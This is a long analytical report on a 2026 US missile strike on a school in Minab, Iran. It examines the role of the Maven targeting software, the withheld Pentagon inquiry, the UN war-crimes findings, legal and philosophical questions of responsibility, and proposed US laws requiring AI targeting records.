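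A US official gave CNN a more defensible reason, saying early findings had shown that the strike needed a thorough inquiry, led from outside Central Command and independent of the agencies involved. The official said this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. The reason has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time. The DIA's review could then have served as evidence without deciding who was at fault.

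The third stage probably wouldn't have established what Maven recommended, since it deals with images and intelligence. The inquiry's interviews with the people involved were more likely to do that. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command had "locked down" what those people said and let only a handful of officers see it. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran therefore couldn't learn from it.

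### Bloomberg's account from inside the inquiry

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, shortly after UN investigators published their legal findings on the strike. It interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, and more than two dozen other people who provided background or described how targeting works. None agreed to be named. The officials described an accumulation of smaller decisions and several missed chances to prevent the strike.

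By their account, the process began with an order for an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which left less time to finalise the targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list because it defends the Persian Gulf and can disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The Minab site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets".

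That sentence is the closest thing to a public answer about the recommendation, but it is less definite than some later summaries. EconoTimes, for example, wrote that Maven had recommended the site. That is the natural reading of Bloomberg's wording, which describes the site going into the software and coming out again. But the wording would also fit a process in which Maven sorted the candidates and officers then drew up the recommended list themselves.

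The officials were clearer about how people used the software, saying that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts partly explained why some staff also expected it to flag stale intelligence. They said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data it puts into Maven, but users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. Palantir employees at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, including former senior officers, keep the software working. They could perhaps have corrected the misunderstanding if anyone had raised it with them.

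Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data. That is a claim about how the contract divides the work, and Bloomberg's two sources broadly supported it. The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, which depends on what counts as a fault. If the data listed the school as a naval facility and Maven processed that data accurately, the software worked as designed.

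Palantir added a consistency check to Maven after the strike, which shows that the check some staff thought they already had could be built within months. Adding it isn't an admission of fault, and companies would be slower to improve their products if everyone treated such additions as one.

Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts of the warnings are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources described warnings about old intelligence that commanders bypassed. Bloomberg's described people who counted on Maven to raise such warnings, which implies that they didn't see any. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in the database or another tool, where senior commanders dismissed them, and staff working in Maven never saw them. The platform CNN's sources meant may also have been Maven itself. In that case the staff were right to expect warnings, and their superiors had overruled those warnings.

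The lessons to draw from the strike depend heavily on this difference. Staff made an error of omission if they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, whereas commanders trusted the software too little if they dismissed correct alerts. The same headquarters could have made both mistakes in the same week.

### The missing civilian harm review

Officials in the inquiry also blamed cuts to civilian harm mitigation, the work of foreseeing and reducing harm to civilians. The Biden administration had built up this work after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. Hegseth dismantled most of it, and staffing across several teams fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

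No one from that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed this partly to a staff shortage and partly to a separate decision to exclude the team from planning and operations. Restoring the posts alone wouldn't fix the problem, because even ten specialists wouldn't have reviewed the site if nobody had consulted them.

The review wasn't mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years. Specialists would map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate how many civilians were present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Bloomberg left open whether this would have raised doubts about the site. It seems more likely to have done so than most of the other checks, because people mapping the surroundings of a base have more reason to look for schools than a targeteer checking a naval facility does. But specialists who began from the same database might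 have counted civilians around the school and none inside it.

ProPublica reported that Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who had advised the programme, thought about what might have been as he followed the news from Minab. His view deserves attention because he knew the work, but he was also defending something he had helped build.

### The unreleased report

Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, had ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general's report reached Central Command in April. The Pentagon has described the investigation as ongoing ever since, but officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. Both descriptions could be accurate if the investigators had finished but their superiors hadn't signed off. A US official told CNN that the delay came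 from having to examine failures that went back years.

Another reason emerged in October. Advisers to Hegseth had told some Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. They had made no final decision on timing. Asked about the school on 20 October, Hegseth said that "when it's time to release it, we will", in an exchange posted by Rupar (2026).

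A week after the 3 November elections, Hegseth held his first Pentagon press conference in six months and took questions only from conservative outlets, according to TheWrap's *Hegseth Dodges Impeachment Questions, Only Calls on Conservative Outlets*. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru, summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that officials still hadn't said what caused the strike. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released the report by early December.

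In July, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened at the Minab school, though he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike. By then the Pentagon had identified the missile as American in its first assessments, and investigators had traced the error to a database entry. That is an unusually full explanation for a strike that the government hasn't accounted for.

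Congress has tried to make the Pentagon release its report. In June senators moved to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days wouldn't start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was ongoing.

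An attempt to impeach Hegseth, partly over the cuts to civilian harm staff before the Minab strike, failed in the House on 10 November. But Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). They will then run the committees that can issue subpoenas, so the report may become public even if the Pentagon does not publish it.

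### The three questions applied to Minab

After nine months of reporting, the public record gives these answers:

| Question | Official answer | Anonymous answer | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system recommend this target? | None | Staff fed the site into Maven, and it emerged among the recommended first-day targets | Whether software or staff put it on the recommended list, how high it ranked, and whether Maven proposed the weapon |
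| Did a person authorise the strike? | Only general assurances that humans decide | Yes, senior commanders approved it | Who they were, and whether they considered the site separately or as part of a list |
| Did that person judge independently of the recommendation? | None | Probably not well: commanders bypassed warnings, and some staff relied too much on Maven | What the approving officer looked at, and whether anyone requested target vetting |

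The answer about authorisation is the firmest. None of these accounts suggests that the missiles were launched without a human order, and Petraeus is almost certainly right to believe that a human made the final decision. But this answer also explains the least, because nobody has identified the officer who gave the order or described what that officer knew.

A military base can be a single entry on a target list, but missiles need coordinates for particular buildings. Maven might therefore have recommended the base but not the school, and officers might then have chosen the buildings and entered the school's coordinates by hand. That would fit The New York Times' account, in which Central Command officers created the coordinates. But The Washington Post reported that Maven supplied coordinates for the targets it suggested, so the software may have supplied the school's as well. If an official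 said that Maven had recommended "the site", that would not establish whether it had recommended the school.

The evidence on whether the officer who approved the strike exercised independent judgement is indirect. Bloomberg's sources said that "some personnel" relied too heavily on Maven, but these may not have included that officer. CNN's sources described the people who approved strikes, but reported only that they acted in haste. A commander who approves an outdated file without checking it, to save time, hasn't necessarily deferred to a machine, because she may have given no thought to where the target came from.

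The anonymous sources all have something at stake. Officials in the inquiry may want to spread the blame across the database, the software and Hegseth's cuts, and away from colleagues who approved the strike. But Bloomberg and CNN each relied on several sources, and their accounts agree with the satellite images and the New York Times' early findings on the central point, that the military worked from an outdated entry. The claim of overreliance on AI has much less outside support. It rests on the judgement of officials who have seen the evidence, and nobody else can check it until the report comes out.

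### Human error or AI error

The strike had several causes, and evidence for one isn't evidence against another. Semafor's headline and many of the articles it answered treated the strike as a choice between two causes. If any of the 2019 analyst's successors had corrected the database, Maven would have received the site labeled as a school and almost certainly wouldn't have returned it as a naval target. If Maven had already had the check that Palantir added later, it might have caught the uncorrected entry. The strike might also not have happened if commanders had heeded the warnings or if a civilian harm specialist had searched for the school online.

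Software can also raise the risk without making an error of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mislabelled school has to get past four independent checks, each with an even chance of catching it. All four will miss it one time in 16. Now suppose that staff drop two of the checks because they think the software does them. The school will get past the remaining two one time in four. The software hasn't malfunctioned, and its maker could truthfully say so, but people's belief in it has made the disaster four times as likely. (Real checks are seldom independent, because most of them start from the same database, so the four checks would have been weaker than this to begin with.)

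"Human error" is too broad to be very useful here. It covers an analyst who wrote her remarks in the wrong tool, a commander who dismissed a warning and an official who cut a team from ten people to one. They acted years apart, with different information and different power to prevent the strike. It also covers whoever gave staff a targeting platform without making sure they knew what it didn't check, an error that involves the AI as much as the humans.

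There is still a good case for stressing the human role. If the Pentagon had switched Maven off and left the database unchanged, planners could have found the same entry and bombed the school anyway. American forces have made such mistakes before without AI. Preventing another one should probably start with the records, because bad records will mislead both people and software.

But the old entry had been in the database for years, so it does not by itself explain why the site was on the list for the first day. The inquiry's sources pointed to the demand for an overwhelming assault, and to Maven, which condensed hours of work on the lists into minutes. Planners working more slowly from a shorter list might have left a minor naval compound for later in the war, or hit it at night or on a Friday, when the classrooms would have been empty. They might equally have scheduled it for the same Saturday.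 To find out, an investigator would need to know how the site ranked among the candidates and what planners would have struck that day without the software.

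## Who is responsible when the recommendation is undisclosed

Some officials think the operator and the chain of command are always responsible, whatever the system recommended. On that view, the commander who approved the Minab strike is responsible for it whether Maven ranked the school first or never returned it.

"Responsible" can mean different things. US Army regulations make a commander responsible for everything her unit does or fails to do, much as a ship's captain answers for a grounding that happened while she was asleep. The commander therefore has to explain the strike, but whether she deserves punishment depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and what she did about it. Whether her government owes the victims' families anything is a separate question.

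### The state

The system's recommendation matters least when deciding whether the state is responsible. Under general rules set out in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Anything soldiers do in their official role is attributable to their state, even if they exceed their orders. A claimant doesn't have to identify the officer who approved a strike or the software the officer used.

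The claimant must show that the strike was unlawful, and an army that made every feasible check may have broken no rule even if it hit a school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) calls this a loophole for accidents. Without a wrongful act, the state isn't responsible, and neither international nor domestic law gives the victims a remedy. Crootof wants new mechanisms to compensate civilians whom armies harm by accident. Such a scheme could pay the families of Minab even if no one learned what Maven recommended.

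Under the present rules, evidence of what the system recommended would mainly help the state's defence. The United States could try to show that Maven had compared recent images of the site and found nothing unusual. But it would struggle to persuade a court that its checks were reasonable if it refused to describe them.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice ruled on mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British destroyers. It held that when one state exclusively controls the territory where the evidence lies, the injured state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Britain had withheld a naval order on grounds of secrecy, and the judges declined to draw any conclusion from that refusal alone. By analogy, circumstantial evidence becomes more important when a government keeps its targeting records secret, but the government's silence is not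 an admission of responsibility.

States can also pay without settling who was at fault. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the airliner the USS Vincennes had shot down. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility. Iran has no obvious court for a claim over Minab, because it based the earlier case partly on a 1955 treaty that the United States has since left.

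### What the UN investigators found

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published legal findings on the Minab strike without any help from the United States. The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), investigators interviewed 73 people for the report, which also covered Iran's own abuses, and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments.

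The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed a war crime at Minab by carrying out an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. In the same paragraph, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), the mission acknowledged that its evidence didn't include American replies to its questions or the full results of the Pentagon's investigation.

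"Reasonable grounds to believe" is the usual standard for UN investigations, as the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran explained in an earlier report. Investigators generally take it to mean that the information would persuade an ordinarily prudent observer that events happened as described. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) use the same words when they decide whether to issue an arrest warrant, but they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

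The mission found that one munition had struck the lower floor of the school and that another had then hit the upper floor, where children had moved. From this and other evidence it concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles had not strayed from the naval base.

The mission found that the United States had broken its duty to "do everything feasible to verify" that it was attacking a military target, according to the Los Angeles Times. It didn't need Maven's output to reach this finding. The school was clearly identifiable and the investigators found no evidence of military use, so an easy check would have revealed the mistake whether a person or a program had put the building on the list.

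Proving a war crime required more than showing careless verification, which can be unlawful without being criminal. The mission found that the United States had been reckless, meaning that it knew about a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

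The people who fired the missiles at Minab meant to hit the building, but the UN fact-finding mission did not find that they knew it was a school. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* is therefore misleading when it describes this as a finding of intent to strike a civilian target. The mission had made that graver finding about Israel in March, when it found that Israeli forces had intentionally attacked a civilian object during the 2025 war with Iran, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026).

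The evidence of recklessness is weaker than the evidence of poor verification. The mission cited the outdated database and what it called the "deprioritisation" of civilian harm mitigation, which it saw in public statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth, according to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Those statements are fair evidence of how the Pentagon treated civilian harm in general, but little evidence of what anyone knew about one building in Minab. CNN's report that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence is much more direct evidence of awareness, and a record of what Maven displayed could be more direct still.

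Lawyers sympathetic to the mission's aims also criticised its reasoning. The Opinio Juris article calls the analysis unconvincing, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as one of reckless failure to verify the target. The headline summary of that piece is that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

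One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" normally describes attacks such as shelling a whole town, whereas these missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The mission could answer that the law's definition covers any attack not directed at a specific military objective, and that a school isn't one, even if the attacker's database lists it as one. But by that reading, every strike on a wrongly identified building is indiscriminate, and telling crimes from accidents depends on the state of mind of the people involved.

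The mission needed even less information to judge a second American strike that day, which killed 22 people at a sports centre and nearby homes in the city of Lamerd. It found the strike indiscriminate regardless of the intended target. The missile scattered tungsten pellets over a populated area. Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report and said its own investigation was continuing. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. Trump said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but it doesn't rebut a finding of recklessness, which doesn't require intent to attack the school.

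The UN fact-finding mission on Iran can't bring charges or order anyone to pay. It urged the United States to compensate the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), and national or international courts may use its findings.

### The officer who approved the strike

The Geneva Centre's *Urgent Debate on the Protection of Children and Education Institutions* (2026) summarizes a March debate at the Human Rights Council in which a speaker asked who in the chain of command was liable. The mission's finding about the United States doesn't settle who is liable, because a criminal court has to establish what a particular person had in mind.

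Courts disagree on what mental state a conviction requires. The ICC's founding treaty generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have mostly held that recklessness isn't enough. The treaty also doesn't list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Under American military law, an officer can commit the lesser offence of dereliction of duty through neglect alone.

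Suppose the same missile hits the same school in four versions of the morning, and only the approving officer's screen differs:

| What the officer saw before approving | What it suggests about her guilt |
|---|---|
| A naval label, a recent review date and a note that staff had checked new images (all wrong) | An honest and probably reasonable mistake |
| A naval label with no date | Neglect, if she had time to ask how old it was |
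| A warning that the intelligence was many years out of date, which she closed | Possibly recklessness, depending on how serious the risk looked |
| The 2019 analyst's remarks about changes to the site | Recklessness, or knowledge if the remarks made clear that it was a school |

The United States would probably be responsible in all four versions. Even in the version most favourable to the officer, someone on the American side had recorded a check that never happened or was done badly. The system's output still matters because the officer's guilt changes from version to version.

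Even without evidence of what was on the screen, prosecutors could sometimes prove what she knew. A colleague might testify that he told her about the school, or she might have mentioned it in an email. But if she relied mainly on Maven, its output would be central evidence for both sides.

When defending commanders, governments most often cite the rule that courts should judge them on the information available at the time and not with hindsight. That rule makes the output even harder to ignore. In the winter of 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to devastate northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were pursuing them. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because his decision had seemed necessary on the facts as they appeared to him. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* adopts the same principle.

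In 2026 the information available to an American commander includes what Maven displays. Nobody can apply the Rendulic rule to the Minab strike without knowing what Maven displayed before it. The rule has limits, since many states understand it to cover information that was reasonably available, which would include a school's public website. But if officials want courts to judge the decision from the commander's point of view, they can't also treat the information she was shown as irrelevant.

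The Vincennes case shows how much blame can depend on what a system displayed. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter and that the crew deferred to it, whereas Kahn and colleagues report that the crew rejected a correct identification. Much of the blame falls on the display's designers in Crootof's account and on the crew in the other. The Navy's investigators recovered the ship's recordings, which showed that the system was right about at least the altitude. It recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Without the recordings, the crew's memory would have been the main evidence.

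A court-martial could force the disclosure of similar evidence, though perhaps only in a closed courtroom. American military rules let a judge give the defence access to classified information, or a summary of it, when it is relevant and necessary to the case. If the government refuses, the judge can dismiss charges. An officer whose screen showed a false review date would have good reason to demand the record.

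Outside a courtroom, an officer who approved a strike cannot force the Pentagon to disclose what the AI system recommended. If the public treats the Pentagon's silence as a sign that she approved the strike blindly, it blames her for someone else's decision to withhold a record that might clear her.

Trials for such strikes are very rare. An American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members administratively and charged none with a crime. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, it punished nobody. In practice, a recommendation is more likely to affect a reprimand or a promotion than a prison sentence, and the public may never learn of either.

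### Commanders further up

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or had reason to know about them and failed to prevent or punish them. For the knowledge requirement, Additional Protocol I refers to information that should have enabled her to conclude that a crime was under way, while the ICC's treaty uses the phrase "should have known".

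Software can't be a subordinate in this sense, because it can't commit a crime. If the officer approved a strike because she honestly believed Maven's false output, there may be no crime for her superior to answer for, but there may be one if she knowingly dismissed a warning. The superior's guilt can therefore depend on what the system showed the officer.

Responsibility can also depend on earlier recommendations. Suppose that in the month before a war, reviewers find 30 buildings among Maven's recommendations that were listed using outdated information, and report them to the general in charge. She now has reason to doubt the rest of the list. If she orders her staff to skip the checks anyway and a strike kills people, a prosecutor could use those reports against her without seeing the recommendation that led to the strike. If nobody reported such errors to her, she has a much better defence.

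The duty to punish continues after the strike. A superior who learns that a subordinate may have acted criminally has to investigate or refer the matter to someone who can. Keeping the findings from the public doesn't breach this duty, since a commander can investigate in secret. But without the findings, outsiders can't tell whether the commander has investigated or referred the matter.

### Palantir and the model makers

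Palantir employees who maintain Maven at Central Command may know much of what it displayed. Those with security clearances could go to prison for disclosing classified output. A standard clause in defence contracts also forbids suppliers to release even unclassified information about a contract without the government's approval. It isn't public whether Palantir's Maven contract contains that clause. If it does, the company would need approval to publish the recommendation in support of its statement that its software wasn't at fault.

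The makers of the language models may know much less. If they keep no prompts or answers, as Palantir's terms suggest, Anthropic or xAI could truthfully say it did not know whether its model had summarised the Minab file.

American law gives both kinds of company strong protection from lawsuits. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

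- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't

The Court reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and combat performance, which the government should make without juries second-guessing it. Suppliers would also pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government in higher prices.

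These conditions are hard to apply to Maven. Companies often change software every few weeks, so a court might doubt that the government had approved precise specifications for the version in use. The condition about warnings would depend on whether Palantir knew that staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and whether it corrected them. A court could settle that from emails and training material without seeing any recommendation.

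A family from Minab would probably lose before a court got that far. Relatives of people on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the US government and several companies that helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the whole case because Congress has kept the government's immunity for claims arising from combat in wartime, and the judges held that the companies were protected too. Under this reasoning, Palantir would be protected even if Maven had labelled a school as a missile battery through its own error and not because of an outdated database.

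Crootof argues that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defective military products. She accepts that suppliers still have a reason to make dependable products, because they want the next contract. Wanting the next contract gives them less reason to tell anyone except the customer about a fault.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests another reason for suppliers to keep quiet. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation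 was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

Crootof reads Anthropic's position as a warning that its product wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and finds it credible because contractors normally have strong incentives to oversell. Under *Boyle*, giving such warnings helps protect suppliers from liability. The Pentagon saw Anthropic's position as an attempt to control how the military fights, and the appeals court accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The limits Anthropic wanted did not cover software that recommends targets to a person, so the dispute does little to clarify who is to blame when such a recommendation is wrong.

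### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers doubt lawyers' usual assumption that somebody was at fault and only the evidence is missing. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to blame someone for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

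Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably. The commander who sent it didn't choose those victims and couldn't have foreseen the choice. Punishing the machine makes little sense. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

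Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that responsibility can be shared. Senior commanders decide where to use a system and under what limits, and developers decide how it works, so each can be partly to blame even if none of them controlled the final act. Sharing blame doesn't help much if everyone acted reasonably, because then no one is at fault.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted that nobody may be responsible for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons, but denied that this was a reason to ban them. They argued that regulators could set a tolerable failure rate for a weapon, as they do for other engineered products. If the weapon exceeds that rate, the maker or the user is at fault. If it doesn't, a particular death may be nobody's fault, and that can be acceptable when the weapon puts fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives. This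 may not console the bereaved, but people already accept it for medicines that occasionally kill a patient.

A responsibility gap is less likely with decision support than with Sparrow's autonomous aircraft, because a person approves each target and could refuse. But a gap can still arise if that person has no practical way to catch an error. If an army has tested the software properly and given an officer good reason to trust it, she may be as blameless as Sparrow's commander when she approves a target based on a plausible but false summary of a forty-page folder.

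### Blame on the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was concerned about the opposite mistake, blaming someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared human operators to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system has an accident, the human nearest to it absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

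One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought a relief valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve had stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Many people blamed the operators. Some Central Command staff may have made a similar mistake with Maven by taking the absence of a flag to mean that the intelligence was current.

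The phrase "humans make decisions" could lead to the same outcome for Minab by directing attention to whoever signed the approval and away from the people who supplied the database, bought the software or cut the civilian harm team. But Elish's account fits a junior targeteer better than a three-star commander, who has the authority to demand better checks. The nearest human is also sometimes at fault, as when a commander dismisses a correct warning to save time.

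So far the Pentagon hasn't publicly blamed anyone for Minab. Its secrecy protects the operator as well as the institution, which isn't what one would expect from Elish's argument. That could change when the report comes out, especially if it names an officer but omits what Maven showed that officer.

### When the missing fact is withheld

These arguments apply differently when officials know what the system recommended but won't say. Matthias's responsibility gap depends on what people could have foreseen and controlled, and withholding the record doesn't change what the commander knew when she approved the strike. If she was reckless, she is still to blame, but the families will have trouble proving it.

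Outsiders can't rule out a real responsibility gap in general, because the withheld record could still reveal one, but the public evidence makes one unlikely at Minab. The known error was an old entry that several analysts failed to correct, which could have happened without an unpredictable learning machine. If officials cited the complexity of AI to explain why nobody could be held responsible, they would be applying Matthias's argument to a case it doesn't fit.

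Sparrow's premise, that a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths, holds up better than his example of a machine that nobody controls. If the premise is right, a government can also make that impossible by hiding the evidence. Sparrow might accept a secret trial that punished the right person, but the families of the dead would have to trust that it had taken place.

Secrecy also weakens the main replies to Sparrow. Simpson and Müller's solution requires a known limit on failures and a known failure rate, and the Pentagon has published neither for Maven. Schulzke's account of shared responsibility requires knowing what each person contributed. Without knowing what the system recommended, outsiders can say that several people share the blame but can't divide it among the analyst, the engineer and the commander.

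Elish's warning matters more when the recommendation is undisclosed, because an institution that controls the evidence can choose whose role to reveal. It could release a recording of an officer approving the target in 20 seconds and withhold the screen she saw, where the target was marked as already checked by staff.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, describes another gap, in which citizens may be unable to get a public body to explain a decision in which AI played a part. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci were concerned partly with systems too opaque for officials to explain. But in the Minab case, officials could release the recommendation, the age of the data behind it and the name of the office that approved the strike, even if no engineer could fully explain how the software ranked the site.

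## Rules that would put the recommendation on record

The Pentagon could release what Maven recommended at Minab, but no American law clearly requires it to. A law requiring disclosure would have to make commands keep a record of each recommendation, let someone outside the chain of command read it, and ensure that the public and the victims' families get an answer.

A government may fail to record what a system recommended, or it may keep a record and not release it. After the 2024 strike at al-Qaim, Iraq, that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether Maven had supported it, so it may never have kept a usable record. For Minab, Iran, a record probably exists, since officials in the inquiry could describe how the site went through Maven, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. A better logging rule would therefore have changed more at al-Qaim than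 at Minab.

### Duties that already exist

The Federal Records Act requires every agency, including the Pentagon, to document its decisions adequately. That duty clearly covers a target folder, but it less clearly covers a ranking that appeared on a screen for an hour, because officials first have to judge the ranking worth keeping as evidence of a decision.

Congress also requires some reporting on military operations. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a lethal operation outside a declared war zone. Under a 2017 law, the Pentagon sends Congress an annual report on operations believed to have killed civilians, with the date, place and estimated toll of each. Neither the notice nor the report has to cover software that helped choose the target.

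### The Senate committee's draft

The most detailed proposal is in the annual defence bill. In June 2026 the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee reported its draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which would regulate autonomous weapons and some of the AI used in lethal targeting. The systems it covers would have to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" good enough for a later review of whether people exercised proper oversight and followed the law of war.

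That standard could be demanding, because a reviewer judging oversight would need some evidence of what the officer looked at and for how long. But the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the draft sets no minimum time for keeping the records. The duty also covers only reviews after an engagement, so a command could delete every recommendation its officers refused.

The draft is unclear about how much of Maven it covers. It lists AI that supports validating a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it during an attack, or working out the conditions of the attack, but not AI that finds or ranks targets. For the harbour warehouse, the command would probably have to record the weapon Maven proposed, but perhaps not the search that returned the building or the ranking that put it near the top. The search and the ranking matter more to the question of who decided. A generous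 reading would include the ranking, because it helps a commander who approves a ranked list decide what to engage. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "nomination" and "prioritization" to the list.

The record duty also has a confusing exemption for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and Maven is not a weapon. The phrase appears to come from Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. Lawyers normally try to give every part of a statute some effect, so the specific list of targeting functions should prevail over the exemption. But if the Pentagon preferred not to keep the records, it could still argue that Maven is exempt.

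The draft also sorts systems into two risk levels and requires the full set of tests only for the upper one. A weapon belongs in the upper level if its failure could endanger human life. An AI tool belongs there if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. The criteria for AI tools don't include danger to civilians, so a program that mislabels one school in ten thousand buildings might do its job well enough to stay in the lower level. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that would oversee the testing.

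Another section, on sources, has had less attention and might help more. It would require companies that supply AI to the Pentagon to attach clear source citations to any text or image their products generate or summarise. An officer reading a summary of the warehouse folder would see that both "naval missile store" and the second document that seemed to confirm it came from the old database. An investigator would later see the same, if somebody had kept the summary. The section doesn't require the date of each source, though the date was the most important fact at Minab.

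### The senators' own bills

Five bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026 differ widely in how much of this they cover.

The clearest proposed rule for decision support is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced in the U.S. Senate. The bill expressly covers "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations". Before the military could use such a system in operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that its logging and record-keeping were good enough for investigations and after-action reviews. The people responsible for a decision would need access to the information behind any significant recommendation, as far as technically feasible. That requirement comes close to Article 36's demand that an officer know why the software suggested a target.

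The bill is weaker on systems already in use because its requirements apply when an official approves a system for deployment. Commands had relied on Maven for years, so the bill's effect on it would depend largely on whether the Pentagon had to approve it again.

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill written by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would require records in almost the same words as the committee's draft. The requirement would apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" the department develops, buys or operates. That would include Maven but also payroll software, and the bill's certification and reporting rules mention only autonomous weapons. Officials would probably end up deciding for themselves which AI tools required targeting records.

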